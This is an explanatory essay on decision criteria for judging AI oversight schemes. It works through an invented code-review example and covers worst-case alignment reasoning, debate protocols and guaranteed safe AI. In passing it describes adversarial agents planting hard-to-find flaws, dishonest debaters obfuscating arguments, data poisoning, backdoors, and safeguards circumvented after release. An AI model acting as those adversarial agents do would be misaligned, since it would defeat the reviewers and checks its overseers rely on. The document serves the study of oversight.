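# Worst case, expected harm or regret: which criterion should judge AI oversight schemes

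## How three rules can rank the same oversight schemes differently

An *oversight scheme* is a fixed plan for checking, limiting or refusing an AI system's work. Not using the system at all also counts as a scheme. Schemes differ in what they cost to run and in what they let through, and usually no scheme is best no matter what the system turns out to be like, so comparing them requires a rule. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, has three prominent ones: choose the scheme whose worst result is least bad, the one that does the least harm on average, or the one whose largest possible shortfall from the best available scheme is smallest. These rules can lead to three different choices even when applied to the same schemes and figures.

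AI-written code is an everyday example. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says in *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) that coding agents now write production code so fast that the bottleneck has moved from writing to review. A team in that position could have an engineer read a sample of the changes (spot checks), have someone read every line before it goes live (full review), or keep the agent out of the codebase (no deployment). There are other options too. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026), an engineer, describes giving up line-by-line reading of AI-written code and relying on tests, guardrails and monitoring, while admitting that it isn't yet safe to stop reading.

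### Choosing before the facts are in

The team has to commit to a scheme before it knows whether its agent is sound, careless or adversarial. A careless agent produces ordinary bugs at a steady rate. An adversarial agent is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims that conflict with those of the people who deploy it, and it tries to get harmful code past its reviewers. Spot checks save effort if the agent is sound, but they are a very bad choice if it is adversarial.

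Much of the vocabulary for this kind of situation comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), a *state* is a description of the world that covers everything relevant to the choice, and an act attaches a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to look at it first, or throw it away. If the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl ruins the five good eggs, while using the saucer only adds some washing-up. If it is good, using the saucer was unnecessary and throwing the egg away wasted it. The options for AI-written code are roughly the same: use it, spend effort inspecting it, or reject it. Code review is less reliable than the saucer, though, because a reviewer can miss things,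 while looking at the egg settles whether it is rotten.

Savage also treats a whole plan as a single act, so "Break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong" is one choice. Real oversight schemes have this form. A team might read one change in ten and, if it finds a serious flaw, read everything for the next month. The team is choosing the whole plan, including the follow-up, and should compare that with the alternatives.

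### Known probabilities and model uncertainty

Sometimes an overseer roughly knows the relevant probabilities. Suppose a team has read ten thousand changes that one agent made on one kind of task and found serious flaws in forty. The team then has good evidence that the next such change has a 0.4% chance of being seriously flawed, and reviewing more changes would make that estimate more precise.

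Under *model uncertainty*, by contrast, the overseer does not know which probability model is right, or whether any of the models under consideration is. The same ten thousand changes provide little evidence about whether the agent is adversarial, because an agent that was waiting for a better opportunity could have left the same record. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss such gaps as identification problems, which are inference problems that do not shrink as the sample grows. In the standard example, a third of people refuse to answer a survey, and asking ten times as many people at the same response rate still leaves a third of the answers missing. Economists speak of *ambiguity* when someone can list the possible states but puts no probabilities on them. Dominitz and Manski give "deep uncertainty" and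 "Knightian uncertainty" as synonyms.

One problem can contain both conditions, and they can be handled separately. The climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests 100 candidate policies against 100 model structures. Within each structure, it averages welfare over the possible parameter values. Across structures, it does not average but looks for the policy whose largest shortfall in any structure is smallest. An overseer could similarly average over an AI system's bug rates within the hypothesis "careless" without assigning that hypothesis a probability. Each loss in the table below is best read as an average over whatever chance remains once the state is fixed.

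Not everyone accepts that an overseer should ever decline to assign probabilities to the states. A *prior* is a set of such probabilities, held before further evidence arrives. Savage defended priors that express only a person's own degrees of belief, and on that view the overseer can always assign a probability to "adversarial", however rough. Dominitz and Manski, writing about missing data, argue that there is often little credible basis for choosing one prior over another. Of the three criteria, only expected harm needs a prior.

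### The three criteria

The *loss* *L*(*a*, *s*) of scheme *a* in state *s* is the harm done plus the cost of the oversight plus any benefit forgone, all on one scale. Economists more often use welfare or payoffs, which are losses with the sign reversed, so "maximin" in their papers is the same rule as minimax loss.

Before applying any criterion, an overseer can throw out dominated schemes. A scheme is dominated if some other scheme does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Hardly anyone disputes this step, but people disagree about how to rank the schemes that remain.

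The *expected-harm criterion* weights each loss by the prior π(*s*) and adds up:

choose *a* to minimise Σₛ π(*s*) · *L*(*a*, *s*)

The *worst-case criterion* drops the probabilities and keeps only the largest loss:

choose *a* to minimise maxₛ *L*(*a*, *s*)

The remaining criterion needs one more quantity. The *regret* of a scheme in a state is its loss minus the loss of the best available scheme in that state:

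*R*(*a*, *s*) = *L*(*a*, *s*) − min_b *L*(*b*, *s*), where *b* runs over all the available schemes

*Minimax regret* then treats regrets the way the worst-case criterion treats losses:

choose *a* to minimise maxₛ *R*(*a*, *s*)

The recommendation to maximise expected welfare goes back to the 1700s. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the worst-case rule in a 1950 book. Savage reviewed that book a year later, objected to the rule's pessimism and proposed the regret version. Their terms can confuse a modern reader, because Savage's own book uses "loss" for what nearly everyone now calls regret, while Wald used "loss" for negative income. Savage avoided "regret" because he thought the word too emotional, and liable to suggest that the person eventually finds out what the right choice would have been. Regret in the technical sense requires neither the emotion nor the discovery. If a team refuses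 to deploy an agent, its regret is the same whether or not it ever learns if the agent was sound.

People confuse the two minimax rules because they look alike. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) distinguishes them with a case in which a planner knows only a range for the average outcome of each of two medical treatments. Suppose the average outcome is between 0.4 and 0.6 for treatment A and between 0.3 and 0.9 for treatment B, where higher is better. The worst-case criterion selects A because its lowest possible outcome is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for B. Minimax regret compares how far each choice could fall short of the other. A could fall short of B by 0.5 (0.9 against 0.4), and B could fall short of A by only 0.3 (0.6 against 0.3), so minimax regret selects B. The choices differ because only minimax regret takes the upper end of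 each range into account.

Regret is a separate criterion only because it judges schemes by their maximum regret. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, note that minimising *expected* regret always leads to the same option as minimising expected cost. Within a state, regret subtracts the same amount from every option's cost, so the averages all shift equally.

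### One table, three winners

This example compares the three schemes for AI-written code across the three kinds of agent. The numbers below are invented and are not estimates for any real system. The overseer starts with a 90% probability that the agent is sound, 9% that it is careless and 1% that it is adversarial.

| Scheme | Sound (90%) | Careless (9%) | Adversarial (1%) | Expected loss | Largest loss |
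|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | 2 | 10 | 100 | **3.7** | 100 |
| Full review | 15 | 18 | 60 | 15.72 | 60 |
| No deployment | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

Spot checks carry a loss of 2 in reviewers' time when nothing is wrong. They let some bugs through when the agent is careless and miss most of what an adversarial agent plants. Full review takes much more work and catches more, though not everything. Not deploying the agent loses 50 in every state, the value of the work it would have done.

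The expected loss of spot checks is 0.9 × 2 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.7. For full review it is 13.5 + 1.62 + 0.6 = 15.72, and for no deployment it is 50. Spot checks therefore have by far the lowest expected harm. The worst-case criterion reverses the order, because the largest possible loss is 100 for spot checks, 60 for full review and 50 for no deployment. Under that criterion, the overseer should refuse to deploy.

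For regret, subtract the smallest number in each column from the rest of that column. Those smallest numbers are 2, 10 and 50.

| Scheme | Sound | Careless | Adversarial | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Full review | 13 | 8 | 10 | **13** |
| No deployment | 48 | 40 | 0 | 48 |

Full review ranks first on regret by a wide margin, although it is not the best scheme in any column. An overseer who knew the state would choose spot checks for a sound or careless agent and no deployment for an adversarial one. Full review ranks first because it is never very far from the best scheme.

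None of the three schemes dominates another, so the first step of the analysis, removing dominated options, eliminates none of them. Manski holds that in such cases no undominated option can be called optimal, and a decision maker can only say that a choice is reasonable by some stated criterion. The rules disagree in other examples too. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, compares five stocks by their payoffs in three economic scenarios. One stock is dominated, and each of the other four ranks first under at least one of five standard rules.

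The ranking by expected harm depends a good deal on the 1% probability of an adversarial agent. If that probability rises while the ratio of sound to careless agents stays at ten to one, spot checks remain the best option until it reaches about 24%. Full review has the smallest expected loss from there to about 78%, and beyond that the overseer should refuse. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) contains a similar threshold. In its model, a human must decide whether to oversee an AI system without knowing what the system knows. Overseeing ends in a shutdown and has a payoff of −*c*. Letting the system act has a payoff of *f*_L in the good case and *f*_H in the bad one, where *f*_H is a loss larger than *c*. The human should oversee once the probability of the bad case exceeds (*f*_L + *c*) / (*f*_L − *f*_H), which is 15% when *f*_L is 10, *f*_H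 is −90 and *c* is 5.

The other two criteria have no such threshold. If the probability of an adversarial agent falls from 1% to one in a million, the worst-case choice is still no deployment and the regret choice is still full review, as long as the adversarial column stays in the table.

### Which states, and what refusing costs

Somebody has to decide whether that column belongs in the table before doing any arithmetic. Without it, spot checks dominate both rivals, so all three criteria choose them. Dominitz and Manski warn that an overseer who lists too few states will dismiss options as dominated when they are not. They also warn against the opposite error, which they call nihilism, of listing so many states that the overseer ignores credible information.

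Adding states can move the answer just as far, and not always towards caution. Suppose the existing codebase may contain a grave flaw that the agent would have found and fixed, and that the losses in that state are 2 for spot checks, 15 for full review and 200 for no deployment. The schemes' largest losses are now 100, 60 and 200, so the worst-case criterion switches from no deployment to full review. If the overseer had given the new state a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss of no deployment would have risen by only 0.15. Anderson and Zachary complain that planners who adopt minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up making a similarly arbitrary choice of a very few scenarios. Savage had no formula for choosing states either, and thought that picking a manageable "small world" to reason about was a matter of judgement and experience. Any list of states also holds only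 what Manski calls known unknowns, so it omits failures that nobody has thought of.

The other choice behind the table is the figure of 50 for no deployment, which represents forgone benefit. An overseer who counted only harm would enter 0 instead, and refusal would then dominate every other scheme. Expected harm favours deployment once forgone benefit exceeds 3.7, minimax regret once it exceeds 31, and the worst case once it exceeds 60. Much of the dispute between a cautious overseer and a permissive one could therefore be about this number, which neither may have written down.

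The result also depends on whether the 50 belongs in every column. One could argue that turning away an adversarial agent forgoes nothing, since its work would have been worthless. If that one entry is changed to 0, the largest regrets become 100 for spot checks, 60 for full review and 48 for no deployment, so minimax regret now favours no deployment as well.

Losses that the overseer cannot affect can also change the worst-case ranking. Anderson and Zachary give the example of planners deciding how much electricity generation to build. If the planners minimise worst-case cost, the cost of hydrogen infrastructure in some scenarios can drive their decision, even though it does not depend on how much generating capacity they build. Suppose, similarly, that a careless agent is a sign of careless agents everywhere, so that in the careless state the firm will lose 100 through other companies'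 software whatever it does about its own. The careless column becomes 110, 118 and 150. The regrets and the gaps between the expected losses do not change. But these figures are now the largest losses for each option, so the worst-case criterion favours spot checks instead of no deployment.

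## The case for worst-case guarantees

Wald's minimax rule gives an overseer a guarantee that doesn't require a prior. The loss from the chosen scheme cannot exceed a known maximum, as long as the true state is in the table. In the code-review example, the maximum for full review is 60.

The promise is also useful to people who have priors but disagree about them. An average can never exceed the largest number that goes into it, so for every prior π:

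Σₛ π(*s*) · *L*(*a*, *s*) ≤ maxₛ *L*(*a*, *s*)

Suppose three members of a safety board put the chance of an adversarial agent at 1%, 30% and 90%, and agree that sound agents are ten times as common as careless ones. They would calculate the expected loss under full review as about 15.7, 28.7 and 55.5 respectively. Even if they never agree on the probability, they can all accept that the expected loss is at most 60.

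Wald borrowed the worst-case rule from game theory. The decision maker moves first, and an imaginary opponent called nature then picks the state of the world that is worst for that choice. The usual objection is that nature has no interest in hurting anyone, but a misaligned AI system might, which is one reason the rule appeals to people who work on AI safety.

### Pessimism about the odds and pessimism in the rule

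Alignment researchers often assume that something will go as badly as it can. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris separates several reasons for doing so and thinks people conflate them. Only some of these reasons support Wald's rule.

One is that an opponent is searching for the overseer's mistakes. Ten clever people can look for hidden traps in the actions that a misaligned system proposes, and the system will probably still find a harmful action that they miss. It is no comfort that only a tiny share of possible actions would be devastating, because the system is looking for exactly those. Blocking some of the routes past a check achieves little if others stay open. (Whether current systems behave like this is a separate, empirical question.)

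A different reason is that most of the available options are bad. Some researchers expect training to produce deceptive systems because it can arrive at them in more ways than at reliably aligned ones. But the training algorithm isn't designed to seek out harmful systems, so if half the systems it could find were aligned, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The risk depends on how common the dangerous systems are. Shlegeris admits to having confused this case with the previous one until just before writing the post.

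The code-review table shows the two separately. The 60 for full review in the adversarial column is what an agent can achieve by looking for its best opportunity, so worst-case reasoning applies there. The 1% at the top of the column is the chance that training produced such an agent at all, and no opponent can raise that number. Someone who thinks that most trainable agents are adversarial should raise it, perhaps to 60%, at which point full review has the lowest expected loss. That person is still averaging, with a higher probability of an adversary. The existence of an adversary is a good reason to apply Wald's rule to the adversary's options, but it doesn't show that an overseer should also apply the rule to whether there is an adversary.

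The argument for working where effort matters most rests entirely on expected value. If the chance of a good outcome, *p*, is a logistic (S-shaped) function of progress on alignment minus the difficulty of the problem, the slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so a little progress raises *p* about 25 times as much in the middle as at those extremes. People who think disaster unlikely should therefore work on worlds worse than they expect, while people who think it likely should work on worlds better than they expect. One reply to the post added that the choice also depends on where everyone else is working.

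Small failure routes can add up, too. Shlegeris imagines a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI system's training data and poisoning the data, and guesses that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would happen 63% of the time. That combined probability justifies having some people work on failures that sound silly individually. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans, is likewise a reason to correct one's estimates while keeping the same criterion.

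One reviewer of the post complained that it lists answers to sceptics without explaining any deep difference between the reasons. The useful difference for an overseer is whether a reason changes the probabilities, the losses or the rule itself.

### What cryptographers get from assuming the worst

The remaining reason on the list, solving a problem in full generality, does favour worst-case assumptions, and Shlegeris explains it with cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. Most people's messages don't attract that much attention, but a method that defeats this eavesdropper also defeats one who reads only some of the messages, and nobody has to estimate how many eavesdroppers there are. If no such method existed, researchers would at least learn that they had to keep eavesdroppers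 away from the messages. Similarly, alignment researchers sometimes assume that they will have no tools for understanding a model's internal workings. They may well expect to have such tools, but they want a method that works without them.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has tested training methods against the worst case for years. Christiano looks for any plausible story in which a proposed method produces a system that deceives its developers and resists correction, and drops the method if there is one. Early cryptographers also reasoned with stories about how someone might learn a secret. They only later arrived at exact definitions such as semantic security, which requires that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents. Alignment doesn't have such definitions yet, so researchers still have to use their judgement to decide which stories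 are plausible. Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives this test, and didn't expect a literal proof of safety even if one was found.

The analogy with cryptography is weaker for deployment decisions than for research. A cryptographer who assumes an eavesdropper sees every message risks working on a harder problem than necessary, whereas an overseer who assumes an agent is adversarial may lose all of its work, even if the agent was sound.

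### When one failure is irreversible

Developers usually measure a model's average performance on examples like those in its training data. Christiano argues that this is not enough for powerful systems, because a single failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. A system might fail only on unfamiliar inputs, or on one input in a billion, and still have an excellent average. Developers would need to know that it never fails too badly.

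Testing may miss many of a system's failures. Christiano supposes, as an illustration, that the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching then finds about 24 failures, and a second year finds one more. The outside world is complex enough to produce many that the testers never reached. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) cite the real example of ChatGPT, which testers evaluated for months but whose safety precautions users got around within a day of its release. They also point out that someone could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

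This argument counts only against averaging over the training distribution, and an overseer who minimises expected harm can use a different distribution and assign a much larger loss to irreversible damage. Suppose the chance of an adversarial agent is 1%, and the losses from one in the code-review table are a hundred times larger (10,000 for spot checks and 6,000 for full review). The expected losses would then be 102.7 for spot checks and 75.12 for full review, so not deploying would have the lowest expected loss, at 50. The overseer needs Wald's rule only if there is no defensible estimate of the chance of an adversary. Christiano's argument helps to establish that there is none, since tests on familiar inputs provide little evidence of how often unfamiliar ones lead to disaster.

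### Debate and the dishonest debater

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems argue about an answer and try to expose flaws in each other's case, and a human judges a small piece of the argument at the end. Theorists try to prove that an honest debater wins no matter what strategy a dishonest one uses, which would be a worst-case guarantee.

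The original 2018 protocol achieved this only for debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the flaw, even if both know there is one. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with it. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true, without finding the flaw. The prover must then say which probability is wrong and in which direction, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A prover who can't locate the flaw it has hidden can't reliably show that any of the estimator's low probabilities is unreasonable.

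By their theorem, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win too, but only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. The protocol rejects correct answers that have no stable argument behind them, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

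"On average" here means averaged over questions, so a dishonest prover could still win on a few. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol whose guarantee holds for each individual question. In the paper's example, Alice defends a claim that is true if a majority of published papers support it, and she says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks a paper at random from the two thirds, so he has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching her. If Alice says instead that exactly 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

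If a debate goes through *d* levels of subclaims, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ measures sensitivity and equals 4 in the two-thirds example. With three levels, catching a lie would take on the order of 4³ = 64 runs of the debate, while an exhaustive search would cover 99³ subclaims, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

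These theorems are about a game, and a developer would have to show more before deploying a trained system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the missing steps for an AI research agent that might sabotage its company's research. The developer would need evidence that the debaters did not avoid high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Human judges would have to reward correct answers reliably, the protocol would have to prevent obfuscated arguments, and the agent would have to work where a few errors can't do much damage. If these conditions hold, debate training limits wrong answers to some small fraction ε. After limiting how often the system errs, the sketch applies worst-case reasoning to the remaining errors, assuming that each does as much harm as a maximally competent adversary could make it do.

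Buhl and colleagues did not think that anyone could make a strong safety argument on this basis in 2025. The theory of the game has improved since then, but an earlier preprint on prover-estimator debate defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error. It is less clear whether training would find the honest strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The judge's errors can also multiply the learner's mistakes. For any constant *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem in which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge errs in *k* rounds.

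The choice of judge also matters because humans and AI models can respond differently to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found this difference after controlling for what judges believed beforehand. The safety case sketch relies on a model that simulates human judges, so this result is a reason not to assume that a weaker AI model could replace them.

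### Guaranteed safe AI and the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. These approaches don't require anyone to understand how the AI system works internally.

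Some of these proofs are worst-case guarantees in Wald's sense. Where people's behaviour is too hard to predict, the world model can list a set of possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, and the verifier has to check the specification against every one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Their scale starts with no world model and rises through black-box simulators and models audited by human experts to models verified against the laws of physics. The top level also has no world model, because the specification has to hold in all possible worlds. They suggest that engineers might manage this for a sensor, but not for social phenomena.

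At any level below the top, the world model may be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone has to choose a value for ε, so the guarantee again depends on a probability, this time about the model instead of the agent. Even if the model predicts well, errors in observation, memory, evaluation or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions, as Yu (2026) notes in *Towards Safe World Models*.

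Verification itself has limits. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, verification scales badly and often can't handle semantic properties, such as "never give harmful advice", which depend on meaning and usually have no mathematical form. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows more generally that any fixed, sound verification system has a complexity threshold beyond which it can't certify cases even if they comply with the policy. A sound system never certifies a case that breaks the policy, so the result is again that safe work gets rejected.

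The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 and has changed course twice. The programme originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it dropped a planned machine-learning project because frontier models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the May 2026 thesis *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million to verification tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity, a much narrower aim than guarantees for general-purpose AI systems.

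### Where the promise runs out

Wald's rule gives useful answers only if something limits the list of states. Suppose an overseer adds a state in which the agent plants a flaw that no reviewer can find, causing a loss of 1,000. Spot checks and full review now have the same worst case, so the rule picks refusal, whose worst-case loss is 50, however good the reviewers are. If someone else then brings back the grave flaw that only the agent would have found, and sets the loss from refusal at 1,000, all three schemes tie and the rule can't rank them.

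Several people raised this problem in the replies to Shlegeris's post. One cited the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning method does well in every conceivable world, and expected most worst-case assumptions to make alignment entirely impossible. Another thought the minimax solution would usually be unacceptably bad even where it was easy to find. A third answered that accurate prediction is impossible in the worst case, but defended a different criterion, low *regret* in the worst case, as a sensible goal.

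Guarding against a single unlikely state can also lead to large losses, because Wald's rule still favours refusal when the chance of an adversarial agent is one in a million. Compared with spot checks, the overseer would then lose 48 (or 40 if the agent is careless) in each of about a million deployments to save 50 in one.

The guarantee does not cover states that nobody listed. Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater might use the same term with different meanings in different subclaims, so that a false claim appears to follow from true ones. Prover-estimator debate has no protection against this. Its theorem would still be correct, but it would show only that the debate reproduces the results of a flawed way of arguing.

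### Making smaller promises

The obvious remedy is to restrict the states considered. Christiano wants worst-case guarantees only against *malign* failures, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. *Benign* failures, such as erratic behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, can still be serious, but Christiano considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. Malign failures may be more tractable because a system becomes competent through training, so whatever makes it competent at causing harm must also do something during training, where developers have a chance to find it. Christiano grants that the boundary between the two isn't always sharp. For example, a system that searches very hard for plans to satisfy a slightly wrong model of someone's preferences has made a small error, but it is also working competently against that person.

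Dalrymple and colleagues respond to a similar objection, that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate models, so such models must be possible. This last argument seems weaker, because humans may be unable to audit the system's model, and a safety proof requires accuracy about everything relevant to the specification, not only about an attacker's target.

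An overseer who restricts the states considered in the worst case concedes a good deal to the defenders of expected harm. Leaving a state out has the same effect on the choice between schemes as giving it a probability of zero, and the overseer will usually leave it out because it seems improbable.

Another remedy is to measure harm against a baseline. Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This excludes losses the overseer can't affect, such as damage from other companies' careless agents. In the code-review table, full review is at most 10 worse than no deployment, and spot checks are at most 50 worse. But an overseer who chooses the scheme with the smallest such figure will always choose no deployment, since it can't be worse than itself. The baseline helps only when it is used to set a limit. For example,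 an overseer who tolerates up to 10 worse than no deployment may use full review. Someone has to choose that limit, though, and if several schemes meet it, the overseer needs another criterion to pick one.

The most practical remedy may be to guarantee one component of a system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, accepts that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks but recommends it for securing many vulnerable components. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also allows for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system. HACMS, a US military research programme, provides a precedent. Ammann recounts that its formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. In late 2025, ARIA's leading idea for a demonstration was a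 verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

A guarantee for one component can change the decision about the whole system. Suppose a verified *sandbox*, a closed environment for running the agent's code, halves the damage an adversarial agent can do, to 50 under spot checks and 30 under full review. The worst-case criterion then switches from no deployment to full review. The new figures hold only while the sandbox's assumptions do. If an engineer copies the agent's code out by hand, the loss under full review can be 60 again. Ammann expects AI to do more and more of the work of finding proofs, which would leave people to check the specifications and the assumptions around them.

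## The case for expected harm

An overseer who applies Wald's rule doesn't have to estimate how likely an adversarial agent is. Defenders of expected harm reply that anyone whose choices are consistent already acts as if they had such a probability. The best-known argument for this is Savage's theorem, which derives the probabilities from conditions on a person's preferences that look hard to reject.

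### Savage's axioms

Savage listed seven axioms about one person's preferences among acts, and *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) explains them one at a time. The first requires the preferences to form an ordering, which means that the person can compare any two acts, and that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.

The second is the *sure-thing principle*. Savage introduced it with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without waiting for the result. The formal axiom is slightly different. It says that if two acts have the same result in some state, that shared result should not affect which act the person prefers. Suppose a fire at a data centre would cause the firm in the code-review example a loss of 40 under either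 spot checks or full review. The choice between the two schemes should then depend only on the other states, so it should stay the same if the loss from the fire were 200. Wald's rule violates this. When the fire causes a loss of 40, the rule ranks full review (largest loss 60) above spot checks (largest loss 100). When the fire causes a loss of 200, that is the largest loss under both schemes, so the rule ranks them equally.

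Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) prove in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that, given the first axiom, the formal axiom is equivalent to a case-by-case rule: if one act is at least as good as another in each of several cases that cover all the possibilities, it is at least as good overall. This makes it harder to accept the businessman's reasoning but dismiss the formal axiom as a technicality.

The next two axioms separate beliefs from values. A person's preference between two outcomes should not depend on the state, and their choice of which event to bet on should not depend on the size of the prize. The fifth axiom only excludes people who are indifferent to everything. The sixth requires that the states can be divided so finely that changing the outcome on any one piece would not reverse a strict preference, which implies that no outcome is infinitely bad. The seventh extends the theory to acts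 with infinitely many possible outcomes.

Savage proved that a person's preferences satisfy all seven axioms if and only if there is a unique probability for every event, and a bounded utility function, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. If utility is the negative of loss, this rule is the expected-harm criterion.

The theorem does not determine what the probabilities should be, so someone who gives an adversarial agent a 1% chance and someone who gives it 60% can both satisfy every axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the derived probabilities also need not match what the person believes. Anderson and Zachary point out that Savage's version requires infinitely many states, although later ones avoid this, many of them by including lotteries over acts. An overseer can also reject an axiom. The first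 axiom may be the easiest to doubt under model uncertainty, because someone who has no idea how likely an adversary is may be unable to rank reviewing everything against refusing to deploy. Savage advised against theories that allow such gaps in preferences.

### The prior behind an undominated scheme

The *complete class theorem* reaches a similar conclusion from a much weaker requirement, only that the overseer avoid dominated schemes. Wald proved the original version. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a current version, in which every undominated (or *admissible*) rule minimizes expected loss for some prior, or is a limit of rules that do, under certain compactness and continuity conditions. A finite table like the one for code review meets these conditions.

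*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) describes the geometry behind the expected-harm criterion. With two states, each scheme is a point on a graph whose axes are the losses in the two states. Choosing between schemes by lottery fills in the region between the points, and the undominated choices lie on its lower-left edge. One can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that none of the region lies below the line. The line's slope gives the odds of the two states under which that point has the lowest expected loss.

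In the code-review example, suppose that sound agents stay ten times as common as careless ones, and let *q* be the chance of an adversarial agent. The expected losses are:

- spot checks: 2.7 × (1 − *q*) + 100 × *q*
- full review: 15.3 × (1 − *q*) + 60 × *q*
- no deployment: 50

These formulas give the thresholds of about 24% and 78% mentioned earlier. So an overseer who refuses to deploy is acting as if an adversary were at least 78% likely, even if the overseer used Wald's rule and claims to have no opinion. Earlier, adding an unavoidable loss of 100 to the careless column changed the choice under Wald's rule from refusal to spot checks. Someone minimising expected harm would make that switch only if *q* fell from above 78% to below 24%, even though nothing about the agent has changed.

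The lotteries matter because they can rule out a scheme that no single scheme dominates. Suppose a fourth scheme has losses of 9, 15 and 81. None of the other three dominates it, but tossing a coin between spot checks and full review gives expected losses of 8.5, 14 and 80, which are lower in every state, so the fourth scheme does not minimise expected harm under any prior.

The theorem has limits because admissible and Bayesian choices don't always coincide. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that without compactness or continuity, some admissible rules are not Bayesian for any prior. A Bayesian choice can also be dominated. For example, an overseer who gives the adversarial state zero probability will be indifferent between spot checks and a scheme that matches them in the other two states but loses 1,000 to an adversary. With finitely many states, giving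 every state a positive probability prevents this. Refusing to deploy is undominated, so the theorem doesn't count against it and only identifies the probabilities that would justify it.

### What information is worth

An overseer can also use these thresholds to decide what to investigate. At a 1% chance of an adversary, learning whether a non-adversarial agent is sound or careless has no value, because spot checks are best for both. Even if every non-adversarial agent were careless, full review would become the better choice only when the chance of an adversary reached about 17%. At 1%, learning the true state with certainty would reduce the expected loss from 3.7 to 3.2, so the overseer should accept at most 0.5 in added loss to learn it. At 24%, the same knowledge would reduce the expected loss from about 26 to 14. Investigation is most useful when the overseer is unsure which side of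 a threshold the agent is on.

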